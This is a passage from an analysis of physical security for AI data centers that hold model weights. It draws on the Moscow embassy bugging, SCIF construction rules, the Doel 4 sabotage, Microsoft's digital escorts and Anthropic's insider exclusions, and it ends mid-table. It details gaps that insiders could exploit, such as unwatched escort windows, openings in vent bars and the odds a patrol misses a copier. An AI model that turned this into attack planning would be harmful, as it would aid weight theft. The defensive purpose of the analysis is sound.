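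Contractors with top secret clearances demolished the eight-story building down to the sixth-floor slab, then added four new floors and a penthouse. Armed guards escorted the materials from Finland. Demolition began in January 1997, and the embassy opened in May 2000, nearly 15 years after work had stopped. The total cost exceeded $370 million. Diplomats do their sensitive work on the new floors and use the old ones for public business.

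In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the US ambassador the plans for the listening devices in the new US embassy building in Moscow. The ambassador replied that people would assume Bakatin had kept a quarter of them back. Once an attacker has had free access to a building, even a list of devices from the attacker can't restore trust in it, because the list may be incomplete.

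A data center is a harder target for this kind of attack than the embassy was. The Soviet state controlled the embassy's builders, whereas a foreign service would have to recruit or plant people in a private crew. A device meant to steal weights would also have to reach a cable, a server or an encryption key, while a microphone can pick up a diplomat's conversation from inside a wall. Some of the mistakes in Moscow would still be easy to repeat. The walls at Abilene include prefabricated panels, which somebody has to inspect at the factory or on arrival. Drawings pass through many subcontractors, so it makes sense to identify the room that holds the encryption keys by a number rather than a descriptive name.

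### US rules for building classified facilities

A 1987 law requires the State Department to certify the security of certain construction projects at its posts abroad before work begins. More detailed rules cover the SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility), a room or building for highly classified intelligence work. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the general policy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) gives the main requirements, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) explains how to meet them.

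Every SCIF project needs a construction security plan before the agency awards the building contract. The plan covers access to the site, the handling of drawings and any precautions for foreign workers. A site security manager writes the plan, inspects the work and reports violations within three business days. A separate accrediting official approves the plan and decides whether the finished SCIF may hold classified material.

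The strictest rules for workers apply outside the United States. The overseas columns below exclude diplomatic compounds, which must also follow State Department rules.

| | In the United States | Abroad, low or medium technical threat | Abroad, high or critical technical threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General construction | US firms, preferably with US citizens | US firms and citizens | US firms and citizens |
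| Finish work | No general clearance requirement | Americans with secret clearance | Americans with top secret clearance |
| Surveillance technicians | Not required | Required unless the contractors have top secret clearance | Same, but starting earlier, with work on adjacent areas |
| Guards | Cleared guards if the threat justifies them | Required, with cleared Americans supervising local guards | Required, with cleared Americans supervising local guards |

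Finish work includes closing up walls, sealing wallboard, fitting trim and painting. The people who do it are the last to see inside a wall, and their work hides anything left there. In Moscow, the Americans had planned to do their own finish work on the top floors, but by then the devices were already in the structure. The current rules therefore also control general construction.

Construction surveillance technicians have top secret clearances and training in surveillance and the building trades. They watch uncleared workers, including those who install the main utilities. Someone must observe the utility work wherever a line enters the SCIF and whenever a crew fills a trench. Cleared guards screen people, vehicles and equipment at the gate and make random checks inside. On military sites abroad, the accrediting official can allow foreign workers or replace the technicians with other precautions.

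The rules for materials abroad are meant to keep suppliers from knowing which items will end up in a SCIF. Cleared Americans may choose up to 35% of the general building stock at random, or 25% in more dangerous countries. They may take more only if they can inspect each item. Materials that they cannot inspect usually come from the United States in guarded or tamper-evident shipments. If an escort loses sight of a shipment, nobody may use it in the SCIF. Buyers may also pick items off a local supplier's shelf without notice or explanation, but should not keep going back to the same shop.

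A data center operator could likewise buy a common stock of door controllers, cameras and sensors for the whole campus, keep it locked up, and choose at random which units go into the data halls. Someone who had tampered with one controller could not count on it reaching a particular door. This works less well for a custom-built power unit that fits only one place.

Within the United States, ICD 705 is much less demanding. The site security manager can consider identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections, but the rules do not require all of them. Builders can be "U.S. persons", including permanent residents and refugees, so copying this rule would expose a private company to less legal risk than a citizens-only rule.

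Sources disagree about which version of ICD 705 is in force. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, describe a 2025 overhaul that required much heavier radio shielding. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) reports that the government withdrew a related planning requirement in May 2026 and that version 1.5.1, from 2021, remains in force until a revision appears. The more recent account is probably right, but a builder planning for 2028 should expect stricter shielding rules. Stolley and colleagues estimate that accreditation alone takes 12 to 18 months, longer than the ten months it took to build a data hall at Abilene.

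### What the SL5 draft adopts

Thiergart and colleagues base their physical requirements on a subset of ICD 705. How much of it a company adopts depends on whether it wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. The protected areas, called Red Zones, need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, intrusion alarms, and entrances with interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is accessible outside a safe, and within 15 minutes if it is locked away. A hall full of running servers seems closer to the five-minute case.

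The draft describes the finished building in some detail but sets no rules for construction crews. It doesn't specify who may pour the floor or close the walls, or who should watch the crews. A company could meet the draft's written requirements for walls and alarms without ever having a surveillance technician on site.

Some SCIF rules also need changing for data centers. ICD 705 generally requires bars or grilles across vents and ducts larger than 96 square inches. The bars can be six inches apart, which stops a person but not a storage drive. The pipe openings at Koeberg had the same weakness. Thiergart and colleagues say that utility openings must not compromise the perimeter. An operator should also specify that nobody can pass a small object through them.

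Under the draft, a company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. In the intelligence agencies' system, the site security manager writes the construction plan and someone else approves it. An AI company could give both jobs to the same person, who might have to tell the chief executive that a billion-dollar building can't open on time. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

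An outside inspector with the power to delay a facility's opening would help, because someone who had not promised anyone an opening date would find it easier to order a wall reopened. This would be only a partial answer, since the company would still be paying the inspector, and a private inspection firm would lack the government's knowledge of recent espionage methods.

The SL5 project has considered stricter rules for builders. The online *SL5 Control Catalog* lists "Distrust Construction Firms" as an optional security assumption, alongside two placeholder entries. The March 2026 draft does not include this assumption, and the project does not appear to have published the entry's contents by December 2026. General industry guidance does not supply such rules either. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles*, published in 2026, tells owners to involve security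 staff before they buy land, but it has no rules for construction crews or handover. The association's advisory board plans to publish more detailed advice.

### Reactors and the arrival of fuel

US nuclear rules treat the construction of a reactor differently from its operation. Subpart K of the fitness-for-duty rules, 10 CFR Part 26, covers workers who build the parts of a plant that matter for safety or security, and those who direct them. They take drug and alcohol tests on the same occasions as workers at an operating plant, except that the owner can replace random testing and behavioral observation with trained monitors who watch for signs that someone is unfit to work.

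Construction supervisors, quality inspectors, security staff and others with more influence over the result come under a fuller testing program. A laborer who paves the parking lot may come under neither that program nor the lighter one. The rules are mainly meant to prevent bad work by impaired people, so they offer only limited protection against sabotage by someone who is sober.

NEI, the nuclear industry's trade group, has separate guidance on security at construction sites. As a plant nears completion, the owner searches the finished areas and locks them down before the fuel arrives. A thorough search might have found the mines in Wilkinson's desk at Koeberg.

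An AI developer can follow the same order because weights, like fuel, arrive late. Excavator operators, roofers and drywall installers can finish and leave before the weights are on site. If the developer waits until then to load the weights, it needs full vetting and close supervision only for the few hundred people who remain or return.

The safest order is to finish the data hall, remove the builders, search the hall, change the locks and passwords, and only then bring in the weights. A nuclear plant must likewise be ready before it receives fuel. The developer can copy encrypted weights to the site earlier if it keeps the decryption key elsewhere, but the security team must then sign off before anyone releases the key.

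A company that trains a model on site cannot delay delivery of the weights until the data hall is secure, because training produces them there. The hall therefore has to be secure before the training run begins. The weights become more valuable as training goes on. A run can last months, and stopping it near the end to fix a security flaw may be very expensive.

Builders come back after handover because new buildings have leaks, faulty breakers and doors that don't close properly, which the contractor usually has to repair under warranty. The contract should require the contractor to finish as many of these repairs as possible before handover. Anyone who returns later should go through the checks for maintenance workers, even if they held a construction badge the week before.

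Waiting until construction ends to bring in the model weights does not remove the risk from devices installed during construction that act later. Reactor owners have a similar problem, since a fault hidden during construction can remain after the fuel arrives. Construction also does not always end before the fuel arrives. The first fuel for the new Vogtle reactors in Georgia arrived in December 2020, but loading did not begin until October 2022, and construction continued in the meantime.

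### Operating halls beside a building site

Waiting for every builder to leave a large data center campus before using any of it can waste many months of use. Abilene has eight buildings, and the last was expected to open about 14 months after the first. If they had opened two months apart, keeping them all empty until the last was ready would have lost 56 building-months of use, an average of seven months per building.

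Few companies would accept that delay. SecurityInfoWatch's *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says* (2026) reports that an industry panel described sites where half the facility is live while thousands of contractors work next door. One panelist said some sites have 5,000 to 7,000 workers and are like small cities.

A company can use the chips in the first finished buildings for less sensitive work while construction continues nearby. It could run older models there, or models whose weights are already public, and keep its most valuable weights out until the neighboring buildings are finished. This gives up some flexibility, and it isn't possible for a company that needs the whole campus for one large training run, because the most valuable weights would be spread across all the buildings.

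If valuable weights have to arrive before construction ends, a physical boundary must separate them from the construction workers. At the peak of construction at Vogtle, about 9,000 people worked on two new reactors beside two that were already running. The running reactors had their own protected area, which construction badges did not open.

Each live building on an AI campus needs its own fence, entrance and badge permissions. Construction workers need parking, toilets, break areas and delivery routes on their own side of the fence. If the nearest toilet is in a live building, workers will find a reason to go in, and guards will get used to letting them.

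SCIF rules for renovations require a barrier that stops builders from entering or seeing the working area. Builders who enter an operating SCIF need a clearance or a cleared escort, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence says specially cleared escorts may be unnecessary if a barrier separates the construction area from the working area. A solid temporary wall therefore greatly reduces the supervision needed, but it must run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, since people could climb over a partition that stops at a false ceiling.

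Shared utilities, such as those in Abilene's central utility halls, are harder to separate than doors, and the SL5 draft does not specify how to separate them. A pipefitter connecting a new hall to an existing chilled-water loop, or an electrician adding a feeder to a running switchboard, may have to work on the live side.

The builder can avoid many of these visits by installing the connections for later phases at the start, with valves and capped pipes outside the live area. SCIF rules allow conduit for future expansion if the builder fills and caps it. Each remaining connection should be scheduled, with named workers, a time limit and supervision in the live hall. If a crew opens a wall or cable route, someone needs to inspect it before the crew closes it.

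Construction dust can set off a smoke detector, and an alarm that covers both the construction area and the live building may unlock doors in the live building and send its guards outside. Separate alarm zones reduce that risk. Fire codes still require that people can get out, so the operator needs guards or cameras at the exits and a check of the hall before work resumes.

Mistakes also repeat across identical halls. Glenn Lemke of Pavion, a security systems company, told the panel that a subcontractor may repeat one mistake 60 or 70 times. At Abilene, a badly fitted door sensor in the first hall could become a weakness in all 32. An independent test of the first finished hall is therefore worth more than its cost suggests, if the builder still has time to correct the others.

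### Removing badges, keys and passwords

Lemke also warned about badges that remain in the system after workers finish their part of the build. These badges can accumulate quickly. If a site has 5,000 workers who stay an average of 42 weeks, about 119 leave each week.

| Time taken to cancel a badge | Active badges belonging to people who have left |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | About 17 |
| One week | About 119 |
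| 30 days | About 510 |

Not all of those 510 people would misuse their badges, but each badge is one that a thief could find or buy. It is also harder for guards to spot an unusual entry when the list is full of people who should not be on it.

The site's operator often doesn't know that a worker has left, because the subcontractor handles the final paycheck. A badge should therefore expire unless the subcontractor renews it. If renewal is weekly and departures are spread evenly through the week, an average of about 60 departed workers would still have active badges. The system could also suspend any badge unused for three days. This would lock out some workers returning from a long weekend, so the badge office would need enough staff to help them quickly.

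Before a hall goes live, the operator should cancel all construction access to it and start a new access list instead of removing names from the old one. The SCIF specifications for overseas projects require the site security manager to keep a list of every worker in the permanent file. They also require a report if someone leaves in unusual circumstances. A data center operator should keep the same kind of worker list, because an investigator who finds a device in a wall three years later will want to know who worked there.

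Workers may leave with keys, passwords and remote access as well as badges. Builders often fit temporary lock cylinders, which the owner replaces at handover so that construction keys stop working. Installers of door, camera and cooling systems may know the administrator passwords, and their companies may still have remote access for support. The operator has to change the passwords, close the installers' accounts and check that no controller still has its factory login. It should do this after the last installer leaves, because a technician who returns to fix a fault will ask for the new password.

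### Searching a hall before handover

The best time to inspect walls, trenches, floor voids and cable routes is before builders close them up. The construction contract can make this inspection a hold point, a stage at which work stops until an inspector has looked inside, taken photographs and signed off. Inspectors also need to compare what they see with the drawings and ask about every cable or box that the drawings do not show.

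A full search should follow before the racks arrive. Searchers can look above ceilings and below raised floors, trace cables to both ends, and scan for radio signals. Some scanners can find electronic parts that are switched off, which is probably why Soviet workers mixed diodes into the embassy's concrete. Those scanners are much less useful once the hall contains thousands of servers.

Installing and testing the racks brings in more people and equipment, so the operator needs another, narrower search just before it releases the keys. This search would cover the racks, their power and cooling connections, and anything crews have opened since the first search. The operator then has to keep the hall locked, because the search is of little use once people have entered unsupervised.

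The overseas SCIF rules require a technical search for new construction only in the most exposed buildings. For other buildings abroad, the accrediting official can usually choose a physical inspection and other precautions instead. But when a project converts uncontrolled space into a SCIF, the builders must strip the space as far as possible, and a technical search is compulsory. This rule is worth copying for a company that takes over a half-built campus, because it has no record of what earlier crews put behind the walls.

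Suppose a search has an 80% chance of finding each hidden device, independently of the others. If an attacker planted three devices, the search would find all of them only about half the time. With ten devices, it would find them all about one time in nine. Sheymov said the KGB planned several overlapping systems for the embassy. Hyde suggested that an attacker might even want searchers to find a few devices and think they had found them all. A discovery should therefore lead to a wider search rather than a quick repair.

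A search that finds nothing still lowers the estimated chance that a device is present. If the operator initially put the chance of a single hidden device at 1%, a search with an 80% chance of finding it would, if it found nothing, reduce that estimate to about 0.2%. The real success rate is unknown and depends on where the device is. It would be high for a transmitter taped above a ceiling tile, but low for a silent component inside a concrete beam or a legitimate-looking door controller with altered software.

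Hyde reported that Americans had recently removed microphones from their Leningrad consulate that seemed to have been there for decades and still worked. The operator should therefore repeat the search after major repairs and design the hall on the assumption that a device remains hidden. Shielded racks and a physical limit on outgoing data can restrict what an undetected device sends out.

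## Escorts and supervision during maintenance

A data hall that passed every search before handover still needs repairs once its servers are running, such as fixing a leaking pump or replacing a failed power supply. The person who knows how to do the work is often employed by the equipment maker, and the operator usually can't vet that person as thoroughly as its own staff. The operator therefore assigns an escort, someone authorized to be in the hall who stays with a visitor who is not. The protection depends on how well the escort can see what the visitor is doing, understand it and stop it.

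### Repairing a leaking cooling unit

Suppose a sensor detects coolant on the floor of a hall whose servers are running a valuable model. The coolant is leaking from a unit that pumps it to a row of racks. The operator's own staff close the valves, switch the row to a spare unit and call the service company.

The work order should list the unit, the fault, the technician, the parts and the time allowed. Someone other than its author needs to approve it, because a person who can issue work orders alone can create a reason for anyone to enter. Approval offers little protection if the order is vague, since "inspect cooling, Hall 3" would justify a technician's presence at almost any rack. Staff also need to see the reported fault, such as a leak, for themselves, in case an intruder with access to the cooling controls has set off a false alarm to bring an accomplice inside.

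At the entrance, guards compare the technician's face and documents with details the service company sent in advance. This check is most likely to fail when the company sends a substitute at short notice, in the right uniform and with the right van. Uptime Institute's *Physical data center security and assessing risks*, a summary of a discussion among operators, mentions an operator who required background checks in service contracts but still worried about delivery people and day laborers from unknown sources. A contract can require the service company to name several technicians in advance, so that the operator can check substitutes before they are needed.

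Before entering, the technician leaves their phone, watch and laptop in a locker, and a guard lists the tools going in. But many repair tools are now digital. A pressure gauge may have memory and a radio, and a guard can't tell by looking whether someone has altered it. The operator can avoid most of this problem by lending technicians its own tools and laptops. A replacement pump still has to come in, probably with a control board inside, so someone who knows the product should inspect it before the visit.

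Two escorts meet the technician at the inner door. They should not help with the repair, because an escort who is holding a flashlight or fetching a wrench is not watching the technician. Before work starts, the operator can also shut down the racks within reach, which clears the weights from their accelerators. In a hall of 500 racks, turning off four during the repair reduces capacity by 0.8%. The rack doors stay locked, because shutting down a rack doesn't stop anyone from taking a drive or installing a device.

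Supervision tends to fail here for ordinary reasons. The escorts can't see the technician's hands behind the unit, the fans are too loud for questions, or the escorts' shift ends halfway through. The job can also change. If the technician finds that the leak is in a hose inside a rack, opening the rack door is a different job and needs a new work order, but at 11 p.m., with one bolt left to undo, most people would open the door without one.

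When a technician leaves with a failed pump, guards check its serial number against the work order and look inside the housing, which is big enough to hide a drive. The pump's controller may also hold passwords and network addresses, so the operator should keep or erase it. Equipment makers often want failed parts back under warranty, so keeping them may cost extra. Failed drives stay behind to be destroyed.

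Finally, someone other than the escorts compares the nearby racks, cables and ports with photographs taken before the job. Photographs don't show anything behind a panel, so the checker also needs records of rack doors opening, servers restarting and new devices connecting. This step is the easiest to skip because the cooling works again and everyone wants to close the work order.

### When a repair can't wait

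If a leak starts at 3 a.m., the operator may have only one escort on duty, and the service company may send whichever technician is available. It helps to separate making the equipment safe from repairing it. Staff on site can close valves and cut power within minutes, without any outsider. Leaving a row of 20 racks off until morning reduces one hall's capacity by 4%, a modest loss that lets the operator wait for a known technician and two escorts.

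Under RAND's SL5, security rules apply even when the system is down. RAND's example is a ban on connecting an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a critical failure. An operator can keep to that rule only if it has bought enough spare equipment, because otherwise every serious fault creates pressure to make an exception.

The rule is about availability and does not cover emergencies such as a fire or a heart attack, when firefighters and paramedics have to get in at once, with no search and perhaps no escort. The interlocking doors that let people through a few at a time need an emergency release. Afterward the operator should treat the hall as if strangers had been in it unsupervised, by checking that everyone has left, inspecting the racks, and replacing any encryption key that someone could have reached.

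An attacker can also cause an emergency on purpose, to get people in or to draw the guards away. Two unexplained leaks in a month should therefore prompt a security investigation as well as repairs.

### What the standards require

NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, has a family of controls for maintenance. An organization that follows it keeps a list of authorized maintenance companies or workers. Anyone on the list who isn't authorized to be near the system alone must be supervised by someone who is, and who has the technical competence to oversee the work. One optional addition requires the organization to clear the system's memory and remove or disconnect its storage before an uncleared technician starts. Another covers people who work near the system without touching it, such as cleaners and building mechanics. The pump technician would fall into this group.

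Thiergart and colleagues built the SL5 draft on this catalog, but version 0.1 adds no maintenance controls because it covers only measures that take years to prepare. The draft's escort rule still applies to visiting technicians. The escort must hold the highest sensitivity level and stay with the visitor throughout, and staff must log everything the visitor does. A technician presumably doesn't count toward the two authorized people who must be present, so every repair would take two escorts.

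RAND's requirements increase more gradually:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | At least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints on every route to the servers | Guards and electronic systems on every route; no one or two people can enter without further approval | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works on the system alone |
| Searches | For intruders, about hourly; for unauthorized devices, about monthly | As at SL3 | Close inspection of every device, about weekly |
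| Phones and other electronics | Removed if a search finds them | Banned in and near the protected equipment | Also, ports, cameras and radio parts of the protected machines removed or disabled |
| Outside companies | No access to the weights | No access to the weights or the protected equipment | As at SL4 |

Patrols and searches limit how long an intruder or a device goes unnoticed, but they don't prevent much. An hourly patrol has only about a 28% chance of passing during the 17 minutes someone needs to copy a terabyte. Even if searches never miss anything, a device planted at a random time stays in place for an average of 15 days with monthly searches, or three and a half days with weekly ones.

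RAND's ban on outside companies at SL4 is stricter than the SL5 draft, which allows vendors in under escort. The ban's effect depends on whether the protected equipment is one machine or an entire data center, and RAND says it could be either. The pump technician can work in the same hall as a single protected machine, but if the whole building is protected, the operator has to do every repair itself. From SL3 upward, RAND also wants the AI company or a high-end security firm to run physical security, rather than the building's owner. At Abilene, OpenAI would have to arrange this through its contracts.

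### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented case of poor escorting took place over the internet. In 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had relied for nearly a decade on engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department did not allow foreigners to handle the data, so US citizens with security clearances, known as digital escorts, worked as go-betweens. An engineer in China opened a request, met an escort on a video call and sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system.

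Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. A staffing company's job ad offered pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as a preference. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that an escort would not know if a script labeled as a server repair did something harmful. NIST's guidance requires escorts for uncleared maintenance workers to be "technically qualified".

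Erickson defended the arrangement, saying that it at least provided a recording and a witness, and that the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, pointed to the escorts' training and the audit logs, and called the remaining risk minimal. ProPublica did not report any attack carried out this way, and wrote that it was difficult to know whether one had happened. The case is therefore strong evidence that supervision was weak, but not that anyone exploited it.

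Cost had a lot to do with the design. Indy Crowley, who negotiated with the government for Microsoft, said defense officials had raised the idea of hiring US citizens to do the maintenance directly. Microsoft considered that too expensive, and escorts became "the path of least resistance". A data center operator would also be tempted to save money, because the cheapest person who satisfies an escort rule has a clearance and no relevant skill.

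After the report, the Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern and began investigating whether the engineers had done any harm. ProPublica later found that a security plan Microsoft had given the department did not mention foreign engineers. In September 2025 the department banned its technology vendors from using China-based staff on its systems, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Vendors must also keep a digital record of maintenance by their other foreign engineers.

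Escorts in a data hall have less time to intervene than the digital escorts, who could read each command before running it. A technician may finish the work before anyone objects. At least one of the two escorts should therefore know the equipment well enough to predict the next step in the repair. The leaking pump needs an escort with cooling experience, and an open server needs a server technician.

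### The drained turbine at Doel 4

On August 5, 2014, someone at the Doel nuclear plant in northern Belgium opened a valve meant to drain the turbine's lubricating oil into a reserve tank during a fire. About 65,000 liters ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The loss of oil badly damaged the turbine, and the reactor stayed offline for four and a half months. The newspaper Business Recorder put the repair cost at €30 million, while Galindo's *Police call for witnesses to identify man suspected of sabotaging nuclear reactor* put it at more than €100 million.

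Prosecutors said publicly that whoever opened the valve at Doel 4 must have been an employee or subcontractor with access to the technical area, and police thought others might have helped. The valve was locked, according to a Harvard report quoted in PBS's *Brussels attacks renew concerns over global nuclear security*. World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* reports that the plant's operator, Electrabel, found it undamaged. The person who opened it therefore probably had a key or knew where to get one.

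No cameras covered the valve, according to The Brussels Times' *The seven-year-long investigation into an attempted sabotage of the Doel* (2021). More than five years after the sabotage, police were still asking the public to identify a white man in dark clothes and glasses from a composite portrait.

Belgium's nuclear regulator responded to the sabotage with more cameras, a revised badge system and a "four eyes" rule, under which employees may enter certain areas only in pairs. The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* reports that the rules applied to every nuclear power station in the country. No similar sabotage at a Belgian plant appears to have become public since, but such acts were already very rare, so this is only slight evidence that the four eyes rule works.

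A two-person rule at the valve would have forced the saboteur to find an accomplice or wait until the other person wasn't paying attention. A camera would have been cheaper and would probably have shown police the saboteur's face. Badges and door checks could have done neither, because they control who enters an area, not what people do there.

The saboteur also used a piece of safety equipment. Data centers have their own emergency power switches, coolant drains and fire suppression controls. People must be able to reach these quickly, but misusing them can shut down a data hall. Many are outside the hall, where no escort rule applies, so they need their own cameras and alarms.

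### Collusion, boredom and deference

A second person makes wrongdoing harder only if the two would not act together. Suppose 2 of an operator's 252 escorts have taken money from the same sponsor. If they are permanent partners, they work about 260 shifts a year together. If the operator pairs escorts at random for each shift, they would work together about once a year and wouldn't know in advance which job they would get. If escorts always work the same time of day, they would work together about three times a year. NIST suggests rotating the people who share an approval duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

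A drawback of random pairing is that partners who barely know each other are less likely to notice that one of them has changed. It also won't help if the person who draws up the roster is corrupt, so pairs should be chosen by a system that supervisors can't edit without being noticed. Partners should also come from different employers, because a manager at a single guard company could otherwise pressure both. Escorts still need vetting and monitoring, as Oakley's case showed.

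Boredom is a more common problem among escorts than bribery. If one visit in 10,000 is hostile and an escort handles one visit on each of 230 shifts a year, that escort will meet a hostile visitor about once every 43 years. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. A pump repair can take three hours, so the two escorts should swap roles regularly and write down each step as it happens, both to stay attentive and to leave a record.

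The operator can give escorts practice by staging violations, in which a technician has agreed to reach for the wrong rack or try to leave with an unlisted part. RAND recommends testing physical security from SL3 and occasionally testing employees' integrity from SL4. If escorts stop only 12 of 20 staged violations, the operator has found a serious weakness that it might never have noticed in years without an incident.

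An escort can notice something odd but defer to the technician's expertise. If the technician says a panel has to come off, the escort, who earns much less and has never repaired a pump, may not want to look foolish or be blamed for a longer outage. Knowledge of the work helps, as does a written list of steps with a rule that work stops if the technician departs from it. The escort can then halt the job without accusing anyone. The service contract should provide payment for the technician's waiting time, and managers should never penalize an escort for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

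### The number of escorts

Suppose a large campus has 30 work parties in its data halls on every shift, about one for each of the 32 halls at Abilene. With two escorts per party and three shifts a day, seven days a week, the operator has to fill 1,260 escort shifts a week. If each escort works five shifts a week, that takes 252 people, or 285 if each works 46 weeks a year.

At an assumed $120,000 a year per person, including benefits and training, 252 escorts would cost about $30 million a year. At the $18 an hour in the Microsoft advertisement, their wages would be about $9.4 million, but they would often lack the technical skill to judge the work they supervised, as Microsoft's escorts did. The 252 escorts would equal about half the permanent workforce that Meta expects at Richland Parish.

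The SL5 draft requires each of these escorts to hold the same level of trust as the custodians of the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people authorized to access weights to the low tens. Adding 252 people at the highest level of trust works against that aim, even if their job is to watch others. The operator can reduce this conflict by vetting escorts to the full standard but giving them no computer accounts and no power to approve work orders.

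The number falls sharply if two escorts cover a zone with several work parties. The figures below assume five parties per zone, or six where some parties have their own escorts.

| Arrangement | Escort shifts a week | People needed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two escorts for each of 30 parties | 1,260 | 252 | $30 million |
| Two escorts for each of six zones | 252 | 51 | $6 million |
| Two escorts for each of six parties at open racks; four zones for the other 24 | 420 | 84 | $10 million |
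| Two escorts per party, with 30 parties by day and 5 on each other shift | 560 | 112 | $13 million |

Zones produce a saving because escorts watch each party less of the time. If each escort can follow only one party at a time, three of the five parties in a zone are unwatched at any moment. The physical work for the TEE.fail attack on a server reportedly took three minutes, which would fit easily into the time a party is unwatched. Zones also don't meet the draft's requirement for continuous escort, at least on a strict reading.

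The mixed arrangement is more defensible. Crews that open racks or handle drives get two escorts of their own. Crews changing lamps or patching floor tiles share two escorts, while the racks around them stay locked and cameras cover the aisle. This fits the Security Industry Association's principle that controls should add only as much friction as the risk justifies. If an operator assigns two skilled escorts to every lamp change, supervisors will soon look for ways around the rule.

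### Reducing the number of visits

An in-house technician with the highest sensitivity level needs no escort. Two of them can carry out a repair while satisfying the two-person rule, so the 60 people the operator pays on each shift can do repairs instead of watching others do them. The operator can also vet and monitor in-house technicians for years. But they combine skill with access, so a dishonest pair could do more harm than almost any visitor. They also can't know every product, and some manufacturers insist on using their own technicians during the warranty period.

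Using fewer brands of equipment makes in-house repair easier, which is partly why the Security Industry Association recommends it. But Thiergart and colleagues ask for a diverse supply base where possible, so that one compromised supplier can't affect everything. Two brands of cooling unit might be a reasonable compromise, since one team can learn both.

Placing equipment outside the data hall means contractors don't have to enter the hall to service it. If the leaking unit stood in a service corridor, with only its pipes passing through the wall, the pump technician would never see a rack. Suppose 12 of the 30 work parties came for cooling and power equipment that the builder had put in such corridors. Only 18 parties would need escorts in the hall, and the number of escorts would fall from 252 to 152. But the decision has to come before construction, and liquid cooling still puts hoses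 inside the racks, where they can leak.

Batching repairs reduces capacity only slightly. Suppose 40 of a hall's 4,000 servers fail each week and technicians come on two fixed days instead of after every failure. Each failed server would wait an average of 1.75 days, so about 10 would be out of service at any time, or 0.25% of the hall. With fixed days, the operator can plan the visits, choose the escorts and search thoroughly afterward. But a visit with 20 open servers is long and repetitive, and tired escorts pay the least attention to the last few. Leaks and electrical faults can't always wait for the next fixed day.

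Robots suit simple, frequent jobs in uniform halls, such as swapping a failed drive or photographing every rack at night. Nobody can bribe or threaten a robot, but whoever controls its software can use its cameras and gripper inside the hall. It would need signed software and, because the SL5 draft bans wireless, a wired connection. It will also break down, and unless the operator's own staff can repair it, the maker's technician will need two escorts.

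## What AI developers are required or have promised to do

An AI developer that leases its data halls usually doesn't choose the builders, guards or escorts. It can still make promises about them, and laws passed since 2024 require the largest developers to have some kind of security plan. Most of these promises and laws concern employees and computer networks. Where they mention contractors, it is rarely clear whether the term includes an electrician employed by the site owner's subcontractor.

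### Anthropic's exclusion of people with access

In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to making its more dangerous models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It called this level of protection the ASL-3 Security Standard. The standard covered attackers including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". Anthropic excluded state programs that target it specifically, including through "insider compromise", and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

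A footnote also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined by their access rather than their skill. This group, which is the best placed to steal the weights, consists of people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access. Anthropic promised to guard only against "basic" insiders, who have neither. A server technician who opens machines every day would therefore seem to be a sophisticated insider, while a talented hacker in the accounts department would be a basic one.

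Until May 14, 2025, the exclusion was narrower, explicitly covering only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's change history (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days after the change, the company released the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic argued that it could exclude states because a model at this level should not add much to their ability to do harm. That argument is weaker for a dishonest technician, who could sell the weights to anyone.

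The 2025 standard listed physical security among the expected protections but gave no rules for it. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic said it would search its premises for intruders and listening devices and stage break-ins to test its physical security. It did not say whether "premises" included the data centers where it rents computers.

### Whether the site operator's workers count

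Anthropic had promised to stop corporate espionage, but its models run in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this arrangement probably put the company in breach of its own policy. He reasoned that an executive at one of these hosts could order a team to take the weights, and that the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.

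Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment but said he could not discuss specific partnerships. His colleague Holden Karnofsky said the May 2025 change had put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorized access, citing the US cybersecurity agency's definition.

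Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the excluded group, where most readers would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Karnofsky was counting people with permission, while Habryka was counting people who could reach the machines. Habryka's count is more useful for assessing the risk from trade workers, because stealing a drive takes only physical access.

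Karnofsky was right that security specialists normally count contractors as insiders. Usually, though, this widens what a company has to defend against, and here it does the opposite:

| Person who tries to steal the weights | If the host's workers are insiders | If only Anthropic's own staff are |
|---|---|---|
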